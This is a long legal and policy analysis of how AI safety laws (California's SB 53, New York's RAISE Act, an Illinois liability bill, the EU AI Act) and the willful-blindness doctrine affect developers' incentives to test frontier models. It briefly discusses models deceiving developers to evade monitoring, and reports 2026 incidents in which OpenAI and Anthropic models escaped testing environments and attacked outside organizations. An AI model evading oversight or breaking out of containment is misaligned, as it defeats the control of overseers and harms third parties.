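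Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialized ones might become just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses. In his veto message, he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and he didn't reject testing as such. He then appointed a group of experts, who emphasized transparency in their 2025 report, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations.

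Supporters saw the lack of prescribed tests as an advantage. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that companies would only have to be open about the methods they had chosen. The burden would be small because the companies were already doing most of this voluntarily. This suggests the law will change little at companies that already test, where its main effect is to make it harder to stop testing.

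Anthropic supported the bill for that reason. It warned that without a legal requirement, competition could push AI companies to do less safety work and publish less about it. It also criticized SB 1047's technical mandates as too prescriptive. This criticism has some merit, since a test described in a 2025 statute could easily be out of date by 2026. But legislators could avoid that problem by requiring tests that meet a current professional standard, without describing the tests in the statute.

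Among the bill's opponents, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that even describing risk tests and safeguards in such detail would make companies spend resources on hypothetical dangers, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the September 2 version, *SB 53* (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected instead that the $500 million revenue threshold would leave out smaller companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This second objection matters for testing because a small developer is likely to have less of a reputation to protect and less money for expensive trials.

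### Where ignorance still helps under SB 53

Several of SB 53's duties begin only when a developer learns something. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Most of these incidents involve actual harm, such as deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of the model. A developer would often learn of such events from the news or the police, so it couldn't avoid the duty to report them by not testing. But a developer also has to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer that barely monitors its models may never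 notice such deception.

The law does not count deception as a reportable incident if it occurs in an evaluation designed to produce it. This is sensible, because it lets developers test whether their models will deceive them without having to report the result as an incident. However, the state may not learn of a worrying result until the developer publishes its summary.

The rule against false statements doesn't apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone isn't enough. If a company with no test results announced that its model couldn't help anyone build a weapon, a court might find that the company believed this but had no reasonable basis for saying so. The company could instead truthfully say "We have not assessed this risk," which wouldn't break the law if its framework had promised no assessment.

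Other disclosure duties apply only to tests a company has run. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If it makes no assessment, it has nothing to summarize. It must also publish assessment results with each new model, but again only if it has made an assessment. Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory disclosure can discourage testing, though the summaries about internal use are confidential, so those tests should pose less risk to a company's reputation.

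SB 53's whistleblower protections have a similar gap because they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer that tests little will probably employ fewer of these people, and they will have less evidence to report. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections in September, although companies often use outside specialists for testing. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

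### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started with much larger fines. The version that both houses passed in 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Assembly committee's July analysis of SB 53. That version gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after becoming aware of it, compared with California's 15 days.

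Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. According to her announcement, the maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and developers still have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

New York's higher maximum fine depends on whether the company has broken the law before, not on what it knew, so a company with a previous violation can't lower its maximum by avoiding a test. But as in California, the reporting deadline depends on knowledge, and developers write the safety plans they must follow. Company B could use its multiple-choice test in both states. The larger fine for repeat violations gives Company A somewhat more reason to keep its promises and perhaps to make fewer of them.

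### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI backed, would shield frontier developers from liability in lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. A victim who could prove only negligence would recover no damages.

This would make a developer's state of mind far more important than it is under SB 53. Suppose two developers release models that help a terrorist make a pathogen. One saw a worrying result in a short test and canceled the follow-up. That is probably reckless, so it would lose the shield. The other never considered biology, which is at most negligent, so the shield would protect it. The first developer would be liable largely because it ran the short test. As with the recklessness-based claims that Henderson and colleagues examined, no test could recover its cost by reducing liability.

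The best argument for a shield is that a developer can take sensible precautions and still face ruinous claims because a criminal misused its model. Juries might also find negligence too readily after a disaster, when a danger that was hard to foresee looks obvious. A protected company might be more willing to release useful models. These reasons support protecting developers that took care, but a recklessness standard also protects developers that took none. A shield that depended on suitable testing would address the same concerns and give companies a reason to test.

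The shield might protect fewer untested models than it appears to. Frontier developers have published frameworks that discuss biological and cyber risks in detail, so they would struggle to persuade a jury that they had never considered these dangers. A victim could argue that releasing a powerful new model without any biology test is reckless in itself. But the victim would have to prove that the company was aware of a substantial risk from this particular model. A company that had run a superficial test could answer that it had looked and found nothing.

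### Federal law and the state rules

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and developers can then choose to follow that rule instead. A developer that makes this choice and breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. The option covers only incident reports, so the developer would still have to publish and follow a framework.

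In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to preempt them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but SB 53 would lose its force if Congress or an agency acting under a federal statute overrode it, or if a court struck it down.

The effect on testing would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress removed them without replacing them, a company like Company A could cancel its promised trial without facing a state fine, and negligence lawsuits would become more important, assuming Congress still allowed them. A federal duty to test would close the gap that Company B uses. California's cities and counties can't close it, because SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers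 manage catastrophic risk.

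## The European Union's duty to test the most capable models

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, a duty that SB 53 lacks. A provider (roughly, a company that puts its model on the European market) breaks the law if it skips the evaluation, even if the model proves harmless.

### Which developers have to test

The duty covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from high-impact capabilities, can spread widely, and significantly affects the European market, for example through foreseeable harm to public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's guidance on these models was drafted on the assumption that the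 duty would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Article 55 applies to providers wherever they are based and sets no minimum revenue. A small developer with a powerful model can therefore face European fines, even though California's don't apply to it.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the computing threshold, based on criteria such as the number of users or the results of capability evaluations. This could discourage a developer whose model is just under the threshold from testing it, since a strong result might bring the model under the stricter rules. Above the threshold, the presumption applies whatever the developer knows about its model.

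### From Article 55 to a release decision

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for evaluations in particular before a model first goes on the market.

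The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. Each company that signs the Code promises to complete the process described in its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) before putting a model on the market.

The company first identifies risks particular to its model, and it must also consider four that the Code specifies. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by a Dutch AI policy organization, covers these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must therefore consider biological risks even if its own staff didn't think of them. The company also writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

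Next, the company analyzes each risk by studying outside evidence, such as past incidents and the abilities of similar models, and by running its own evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A quick test of the public version would therefore not be enough.

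The company then compares its estimate of each risk with acceptance criteria that it wrote and justified in advance, including tiers of increasing danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes that signatories must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether the risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, the company adds mitigations and assesses the model again.

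Signatories tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, what they did. They also give the Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. During development, they run simpler tests, such as automated ones, at points they have set in advance. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

### Fines for negligence

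Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could pay up to €300 million, compared with up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

Because negligence is enough, the Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company knew of a danger. It only has to show that the company was negligent in failing to evaluate the model. Suppose a frontier developer releases a model without testing whether it can help make a pathogen. The Commission would ask whether a careful provider would have realized that it had to run such a test, and a company that publishes papers on biological risk could hardly deny it. The Commission would not have to show that the model was dangerous. Nor would it have to work out what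 the missing test would have found, which is the hardest part of applying a constructive-knowledge rule.

The maximum fine is the same for intentional and negligent breaches, so ignorance doesn't lower it. Knowledge could still affect the amount, since the Commission has to consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of the breach and may regard a deliberate one as graver. A company that found a danger and ignored it would also have broken its duty to reduce the risk, so it might pay more than a company that never tested, though both could pay a large fine.

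Making it a breach to skip the test also lowers the penalty needed to make testing the cheaper choice. In the original example, a developer that skipped the test paid a penalty only if its model had the dangerous capability, a 20% chance. Under Article 55, the Commission can fine the developer for skipping the test whether or not the model has the capability. Testing, and fixing whatever the test finds, costs the developer $0.66 million on average. With a 50% chance of punishment, any fine above $1.32 million for skipping makes testing cheaper, even if the Commission never fines the developer for the dangerous capability. Without a duty to test, the penalty for an unknowing violation had to exceed $8.25 million to make testing cheaper.

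If the fine were €15 million and a euro equaled a dollar, skipping the tests would be cheaper only if the chance of punishment were below about 4.4%. This assumes that a company that tests properly pays nothing for a danger it misses, which is plausible because it wouldn't have been negligent.

The duty also gives developers a reason to test models they think are probably safe. Under the flat $10 million penalty, the developer skipped the test if it thought the chance that its model had the capability was below about 16%. Under a duty to test, a low chance slightly reduces the expected cost of testing, because the developer is less likely to have to pay for mitigation, while the fine for skipping the test stays the same.

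### How the Commission can investigate

In the EU, missing test records can be evidence of a breach. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that Article 55 requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. A company that never ran the test has no test records to send, and the Commission can fine it if it sends misleading information instead.

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can also test the model when a provider's documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. A developer that avoids a test therefore can't be sure that nobody else will run it. If the AI Office finds the danger first, the developer may have to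 explain why it didn't, and the Commission can require it to add safeguards or withdraw the model.

This threat depends on how many models the AI Office can examine. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. The Act doesn't require the office to test every model before release, and good tests take time and specialist knowledge. Access can also be slow. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before getting it in June 2026. The Commission had no power to compel access then, so future requests may go faster.

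Developers' employees could make up for some of the AI Office's shortage of staff. The office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A single employee could reveal that managers canceled a test, and the office could then request the records without testing the model itself.

### How easy a test can be

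Company B, which complied with SB 53 by giving its model only a multiple-choice biology test, would find it harder to comply in Europe. Other developers use expert red-teaming and trials with novices, so a multiple-choice test alone probably doesn't reflect the state of the art for a frontier model. Company B also couldn't weaken its framework, because a signatory's updated framework must still be at least state of the art.

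But neither the Act nor the Code requires a particular biology test. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people among the Code's examples. A developer could choose a difficult benchmark over a trial with novices and argue that the benchmark was enough. What counts as "state of the art" also depends partly on what the leading companies do. If they all cut back on expensive trials, the Commission would find it harder to say that any one of them had fallen short.

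The Code allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. This makes sense for a weak model. If a model can't answer textbook questions about viruses, a long laboratory trial isn't needed to show that it can't guide someone through making a virus. The exception should rarely apply to a frontier model, because even careful tests can't rule out a dangerous capability.

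Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Few people are qualified to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, so some companies may honestly fail to find an evaluator in time. But a company that wants to avoid outside testing could also search half-heartedly.

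Perhaps the largest gap is that companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company could run an excellent test, learn that its model gives novices substantial help, and conclude that the risk is acceptable because its highest risk tier requires something worse. The company has to justify its tiers to the AI Office, so the office can object. But they would then be disputing how much risk is tolerable, and the Code doesn't give a number for that.

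The duty is therefore better at preventing companies from skipping tests than from running poor ones. The Commission can easily tell when a company has no test results. If the company ran a mediocre test, its lawyers could defend it, and the Commission would have to show that the test fell below the state of the art and that a careful provider would have known this.

### Signing or refusing the Code

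Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, also includes Microsoft, IBM and Cohere. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has committed to the testing process but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code could harm innovation in Europe, as ALLAI notes.

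Meta still has to test any model that meets the Act's definition. Article 55 requires a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European technical standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta can design its own process, but it has to persuade the Commission that the process is good enough. Unlike under SB 53, a company that promises nothing still has a duty to test, and showing that it has complied takes more work.

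A company that signs the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is published, although under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code. The Act doesn't specify whether these commitments should lower or raise the fine. A company that kept most of them would presumably ask for a reduction, and the Commission might cite broken commitments to justify a larger fine.

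### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers generally have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The digital omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act, didn't delay these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's current text of the Act marks every passage the omnibus changed, and Articles 91, 92 and 101 have no such marks.

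The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers available if these are not enough. Mätzler reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

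Two incidents that summer were the first test of the law. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

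*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not yet announced a fine under Article 101.

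The companies may have a good defense. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before putting them on the market. Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the law because they happened during testing. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories of the Code promise to assess models throughout their lifecycle. If the lawyers are right, a company could use a powerful model internally without any European duty to test it until the company decided to sell it.

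Fines in these cases could also make companies less willing to run demanding cyber tests, because a developer that gives its models fewer chances to attack computers during tests will have fewer escapes to explain. The Commission could limit this effect by making clear that it was punishing poor containment, not what the tests revealed. A company that dropped the tests would risk a separate fine under Article 55 when it released the model, so it would probably do better to build a more secure testing environment.

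## Willful blindness after Global-Tech v. SEB

Unlike the European Commission, an American enforcer seeking a higher fine for a knowing violation would have to prove knowledge. If the company had chosen not to test, the enforcer would probably argue willful blindness, which courts treat as knowledge. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute about a deep fryer.

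### The copied deep fryer

SEB, a French company, invented a home deep fryer that stays cool on the outside and obtained a US patent for it in 1991. In 1997 an American competitor, Sunbeam, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The SEB fryer had no US patent markings, because SEB had made it for sale abroad. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

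SEB sued Sunbeam, settled, and then sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other companies to infringe the patent. Pentalpha argued that it hadn't known about the patent until Sunbeam told it about the first lawsuit in April 1998. A jury found for SEB. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the verdict, reasoning that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent.

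The Supreme Court held, by 8 votes to 1, that a company induces infringement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe a patent. Justice Alito's majority opinion rejected the Federal Circuit's standard of deliberate indifference to a known risk, but upheld the verdict because the jury could have found that the defendant, Pentalpha, was willfully blind. Under the opinion, a defendant is willfully blind only if it subjectively believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning it.

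The Federal Circuit's standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk, falls short of both requirements for willful blindness. People can know of a risk without thinking it highly probable, and they can be indifferent to the truth without trying to avoid it. Alito wanted to keep willful blindness separate from recklessness. An AI company that discusses biological weapons in its safety framework clearly knows of a risk. Under the Federal Circuit's standard, it might count as knowing its model was dangerous if it then skipped a biology test, even if it thought the model was probably safe.

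The evidence against Pentalpha was circumstantial. The company had researched the market and chosen to copy SEB's fryer, which suggested it considered the technology advanced and valuable. Its chief executive, John Sham, held US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings. Alito found it "even more telling" that Sham hadn't told the lawyer about the copying, and could think of no motive except plausible deniability. When asked whether the lawyer would have done better with that information, Sham answered only that a patent search is not an easy job.

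An AI company might similarly hire an outside evaluator without mentioning an internal result that showed where to look. It would have a reassuring report, but its silence would be evidence that it suspected a dangerous capability and avoided confirming it.

### Justice Kennedy's dissent

Justice Kennedy agreed that the patent law required knowledge, but he argued that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges shouldn't widen a law by analogy. In his view, a company that concludes its product doesn't infringe a patent can't know that it does, even if the company thinks there is a high probability of infringement.

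Kennedy also doubted the usual justification for the doctrine, that willfully blind people are as blameworthy as those who know. He asked whether a defense lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the stand is as guilty as one who knowingly arranges the lie. He thought legislators should answer such questions. Even if the blame were equal, he argued, that would be a reason for criminal punishment but not for patent liability, because the purpose of patent law is to promote invention.

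Kennedy added that the doctrine was unnecessary in this case, because knowledge doesn't require certainty and a jury might infer from Sham's conduct that he actually knew. An enforcer with strong evidence that a developer avoided a test could make the same argument and might win even before a judge who rejects willful blindness.

### How the tests differ

Kennedy had raised similar objections 35 years earlier, as an appeals judge in the case of Charles Jewell. A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. Jewell looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an empty space but didn't investigate it. Customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell if his ignorance resulted entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".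 In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), Judge Browning upheld the conviction and warned that drug traffickers would exploit deliberate ignorance if it were a defense.

Kennedy objected that this instruction didn't mention high probability. His example was a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package on vacation in Mexico. The child may purposely avoid finding out what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs.

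He preferred section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on. Under this section, people know a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it doesn't. The definition doesn't require them to have avoided learning the fact, so it covers someone who had no way to check.

The Code limits this definition to existing facts and excludes the future results of a person's conduct. A model's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen is an existing fact on the day of release, while any later attack by a terrorist using the model is a future result. The definition would therefore fit a penalty for knowingly releasing a model with a dangerous capability better than a penalty for knowingly causing an attack.

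In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had decided *Jewell*, reconsidered its test. Carmen Heredia had driven her aunt's car toward a checkpoint with 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. She had noticed a detergent smell and disbelieved her aunt's explanation for it. She admitted suspecting drugs, but said she became suspicious only after passing the last exit, when it was too dangerous to pull over. *United States v. Heredia* (Kozinski 2007) held that the jury had to find that she was aware of a high probability of drugs and deliberately avoided learning the truth. The jury did not have to find that she wanted a defense in case of prosecution, a motive that some of the court's earlier rulings and three other federal appeals courts had required.

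The table compares the four tests.

| Test | Belief | Avoidance | Wish for a legal defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jewell* (1976) | High probability, which the majority thought the instruction implied | Ignorance due entirely to a conscious purpose to avoid the truth | Not part of the instruction |
| Model Penal Code | Awareness of a high probability, with no actual belief to the contrary | Not required | Not required |
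| *Heredia* (2007) | Awareness of a high probability, with no actual belief to the contrary | Deliberately avoiding the truth | Not required |
| *Global-Tech* (2011) | Belief in a high probability | Deliberate actions to avoid learning the fact | Not addressed |

Legal scholar Simons (2022) criticizes *Global-Tech* for glossing over these differences, and argues that even *Heredia* doesn't really require proof of deliberate avoidance. The *Heredia* jury instruction includes the word "deliberately", but Kozinski's explanation of it supports Simons's reading. He wrote that people who fail to investigate because of coercion, an emergency or the lack of a meaningful choice have not acted deliberately, which suggests that almost anyone else who suspects something and doesn't check has acted deliberately.

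It is unclear whether not running a test is enough for willful blindness. Alito faulted the Federal Circuit for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid the truth, and a developer could say it made none. But the Ninth Circuit (2016), in a ruling that doesn't count as precedent, accepted that failing to ask questions can be deliberate ignorance if the circumstances are suspicious enough. In that case, strangers had offered the defendant $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat, and he had ridden for hours in a van to a deserted beach at midnight.

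### Three developers that didn't know

Suppose again that a law forbids releasing a model that can help a novice make a pathogen unless the developer has blocked that use. The maximum fine is $1 million, or $10 million for a knowing violation. Companies C, D and E each release such a model without the block, and the court applies *Global-Tech*.

Company C runs a short test, gets an alarming result and cancels the longer follow-up. Whether its managers thought the danger highly probable depends partly on how reliable they considered the short test. Suppose 20% of comparable models have a dangerous capability, and the test flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. Out of 100 models, it flags 16 dangerous ones and 8 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 67% chance of being dangerous. If the test instead flags 30% of harmless models, the chance falls to 40%.

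The courts in these cases didn't say what percentage counts as a high probability. In *Criminally Ignorant*, legal philosopher Alexander Sarch (2019) treats 60% as high in one example and 30–40% as too low in another. But the requirement concerns what the managers believed, so their messages matter more than the statistics. The Ninth Circuit (2018) found that a driver met the belief requirement because he admitted that "of course" he suspected he was carrying drugs. A manager's message saying that the model obviously had the dangerous capability would be similarly damaging.

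Canceling the follow-up is a deliberate action, so whether it meets the avoidance requirement would depend on why Company C canceled it. Managers weren't willfully blind if engineers had found a fault in the short test and the managers honestly concluded that the result was wrong, but they probably were if they told staff to stop before anyone confirmed the result.

A company that canceled the test to meet a release date is harder to classify. According to Sarch, most courts require that the defendant acted in order to stay ignorant, but some suggest it is enough that the defendant knew the choice would have that effect. Company C would probably count as knowing unless it could show an honest reason to disbelieve the result. The enforcer could also argue that Company C's managers actually knew, and offer willful blindness as an alternative. Kozinski allowed prosecutors to do this in *Heredia*,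 even though the two theories contradict each other.

Company D never tests for dangerous biological capabilities, although four of its five closest rivals have reported them in similar models. This resembles a dispute in *Heredia* about FedEx. Judge Kleinfeld agreed with the result but worried that Judge Kozinski's test would make FedEx a criminal, because the company knows that some of its packages must contain drugs. Kozinski answered that a tiny percentage of suspicious packages doesn't make it highly probable that any particular package contains drugs, though a package leaking white powder would be different.

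Company D has no leaking package, but four out of five is much more than a tiny percentage. If its managers read the reports and thought their model was much like the others, they probably believed it had the capability. They could reply that they had removed biology papers from the training data and expected this to prevent it. The court would want to know whether anyone gave this explanation before release or the lawyers thought of it afterwards.

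Even if Company D's managers believed the danger was highly probable, the company may have done nothing to avoid learning about it beyond not testing. The company would probably be reckless, but it would probably not count as knowing under Alito's requirement of deliberate actions. That could change if the enforcer found a rejected proposal for the test, or an instruction to keep the rivals' reports from the safety team.

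Company E tests carefully for every danger it and other experts have identified, but its model helps novices in a way nobody had thought of. Nobody at the company believed this capability was probable, so the company was not willfully blind, and it may not even have been negligent. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, also excludes people who were "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

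### The company that never becomes suspicious

A company could also avoid the higher fine by making sure that nobody there suspects the model is dangerous. It could run no preliminary tests, employ no biologists and ignore its rivals' results. If executives arranged this because they already thought the model was probably dangerous, a court could find willful blindness. But if they adopted the policy before the model existed and never thought about its abilities, they would lack the required belief that it was probably dangerous, so even deliberate avoidance wouldn't count as willful blindness.

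The doctrine therefore encourages companies to finish investigations but can discourage them from starting. Suppose the chance of punishment is 50%. If Company C releases its model after an alarm that implies a 67% chance of danger, and a court would treat the company as knowing of the danger, its expected fine is about $3.3 million. A conclusive follow-up for $0.5 million, plus a $1 million fix if needed, would cost about $1.2 million on average, so Company C should continue investigating.

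A company that never starts testing has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous model. It faces at most the $1 million fine, and its expected fine is $0.1 million. If it runs the short test and properly follows up every alarm, it can expect to pay about $0.3 million plus the cost of the short test. A company that cared only about these costs would not run the short test.

A developer's published framework may show that the developer knows some models could be dangerous, but that is not the same as believing that a particular model probably is. In a large company, the engineer who suspects a danger may not be the manager who cancels the test. Whether courts can combine the engineer's suspicion with the manager's decision depends on the theory of collective knowledge.

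### When chosen ignorance is as bad as knowledge

Sarch's book opens with the chief executive of an imaginary car company who suspects, correctly, that middle managers are faking emissions tests. Advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never mention the subject to him again. Sarch argues that if ignorance always excused people like this executive, they would have an incentive to break the law without finding out the facts.

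That incentive explains why courts want the doctrine, but not why a willfully blind person deserves the same punishment as someone who knew. Courts usually justify equal punishment by claiming that the two are equally blameworthy. Sarch examines this claim by comparing two people who do the same thing in the same circumstances, except that one knows the relevant fact and the other deliberately avoids learning it. He concludes that they are equally blameworthy in some cases but not all, and that courts should apply the doctrine more narrowly.

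According to Agule's *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch's explanation is that a willfully blind person commits two wrongs. Jewell recklessly drove a car that might contain drugs. He also broke a duty to find out about that risk, a duty people have only when they realize their plans might harm interests the law protects. Both wrongs show disregard for the same interests, so Sarch combines the blame for them. The total can equal the blame for knowing wrongdoing, for instance when investigating would have been easy and there was no legally recognized reason not to. Another review, *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, adds that willful blindness seems less blameworthy if the person had a justification or excuse for it.

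On this view, Company C is about as blameworthy as a company that knew. Its managers realized that releasing the model might endanger many people, and they could have found out more for half a million dollars. The case would be weaker if the only useful follow-up had required growing a dangerous pathogen, because the company would then have had a good reason not to run it. But it would still bear some blame, since it could have delayed the release.

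Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, argues for extending the doctrine beyond conscious efforts to stay ignorant, because lawyers, accountants and other professionals also have an incentive to recklessly remain ignorant of a client's fraud. He would treat repeated reckless ignorance as knowledge if it is as blameworthy as knowledge. His proposal might cover Company D if it had skipped the biology test release after release while the evidence from rivals accumulated.

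The usual objection to widening the doctrine is that it would treat carelessness as knowledge. In *Jewell*, Browning quoted the English scholar Glanville Williams, who warned that judges tend to forget how narrow the doctrine is. Williams thought any wider definition would make it indistinguishable from negligently failing to find something out. In *Heredia*, Kleinfeld wrote that the majority had already imposed a duty to investigate that Congress never enacted. He thought that duty could apply to a man who puts his aging hippie mother's suitcase in the car without searching it for marijuana.

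This objection applies only partly to Sarch's proposal. He requires actual suspicion before ignorance can count as knowledge, so a company that should have been suspicious but wasn't would not count as knowing. He would treat some people whose ignorance is motivated, but who aren't fully aware of the risk, only as reckless. His extension therefore counts some recklessness, but no negligence, as knowledge. If a law's higher penalty tier covers only knowing violations, a company that never became suspicious would still face the lower tier.

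Agule objects that even this goes too far. He imagines a version of Jewell who has no way to find the hidden drugs and drives for nearly two hours, repeatedly thinking that the car probably contains contraband. This driver is more blameworthy than one who takes the same risk for a few minutes, because he passes up more chances to stop. Sarch's reasoning seems to allow convicting him of a crime that requires knowledge, although he never avoided learning anything. By the same reasoning, a developer that kept a worrying model on sale for a year might count as a knowing violator simply because time had passed.

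Agule would rather punish such conduct openly as an aggravated form of recklessness. He worries that broadening the meaning of "knowledge" deprives people of fair notice when recklessness isn't already an offense, as in Jewell's case. Legislators writing a new AI law could avoid this problem by making recklessness an offense with its own penalty.

### A civil law that says only "knowing"

*Jewell* and *Heredia* were criminal cases, while the penalties in AI laws are mostly civil. *Global-Tech* was a civil case, but Alito wrote only that he saw no reason the doctrine shouldn't apply to lawsuits for induced patent infringement. A court would still have to decide whether "knowing" in an AI law includes willful blindness.

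The best argument that "knowledge" includes willful blindness is that legislators use the word with its settled legal meaning. Browning assumed this about Congress in 1976, and by 2011 every federal appeals court except possibly the one in Washington, D.C., had accepted the doctrine in criminal cases. Kennedy thought it was a poor reason to extend the doctrine beyond criminal law that willfully blind people are as blameworthy as those who know. But civil fines are also meant to deter, which supports the broader reading, because a fine is a weak deterrent if a company can reduce it by canceling a test.

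Simons, however, calls it a "largely unexamined assumption" that judges are following legislators' wishes when they expand "knowledge" in this way. Judge Graber, dissenting in *Heredia*, pointed out that Congress had written "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" elsewhere in the same drug law, and inferred that it meant only knowledge where it used the word alone. Kozinski replied, convincingly, that a person can have reasonable cause to believe something without believing it, so Congress's use of this lower standard elsewhere doesn't show that it wanted to excuse willful blindness.

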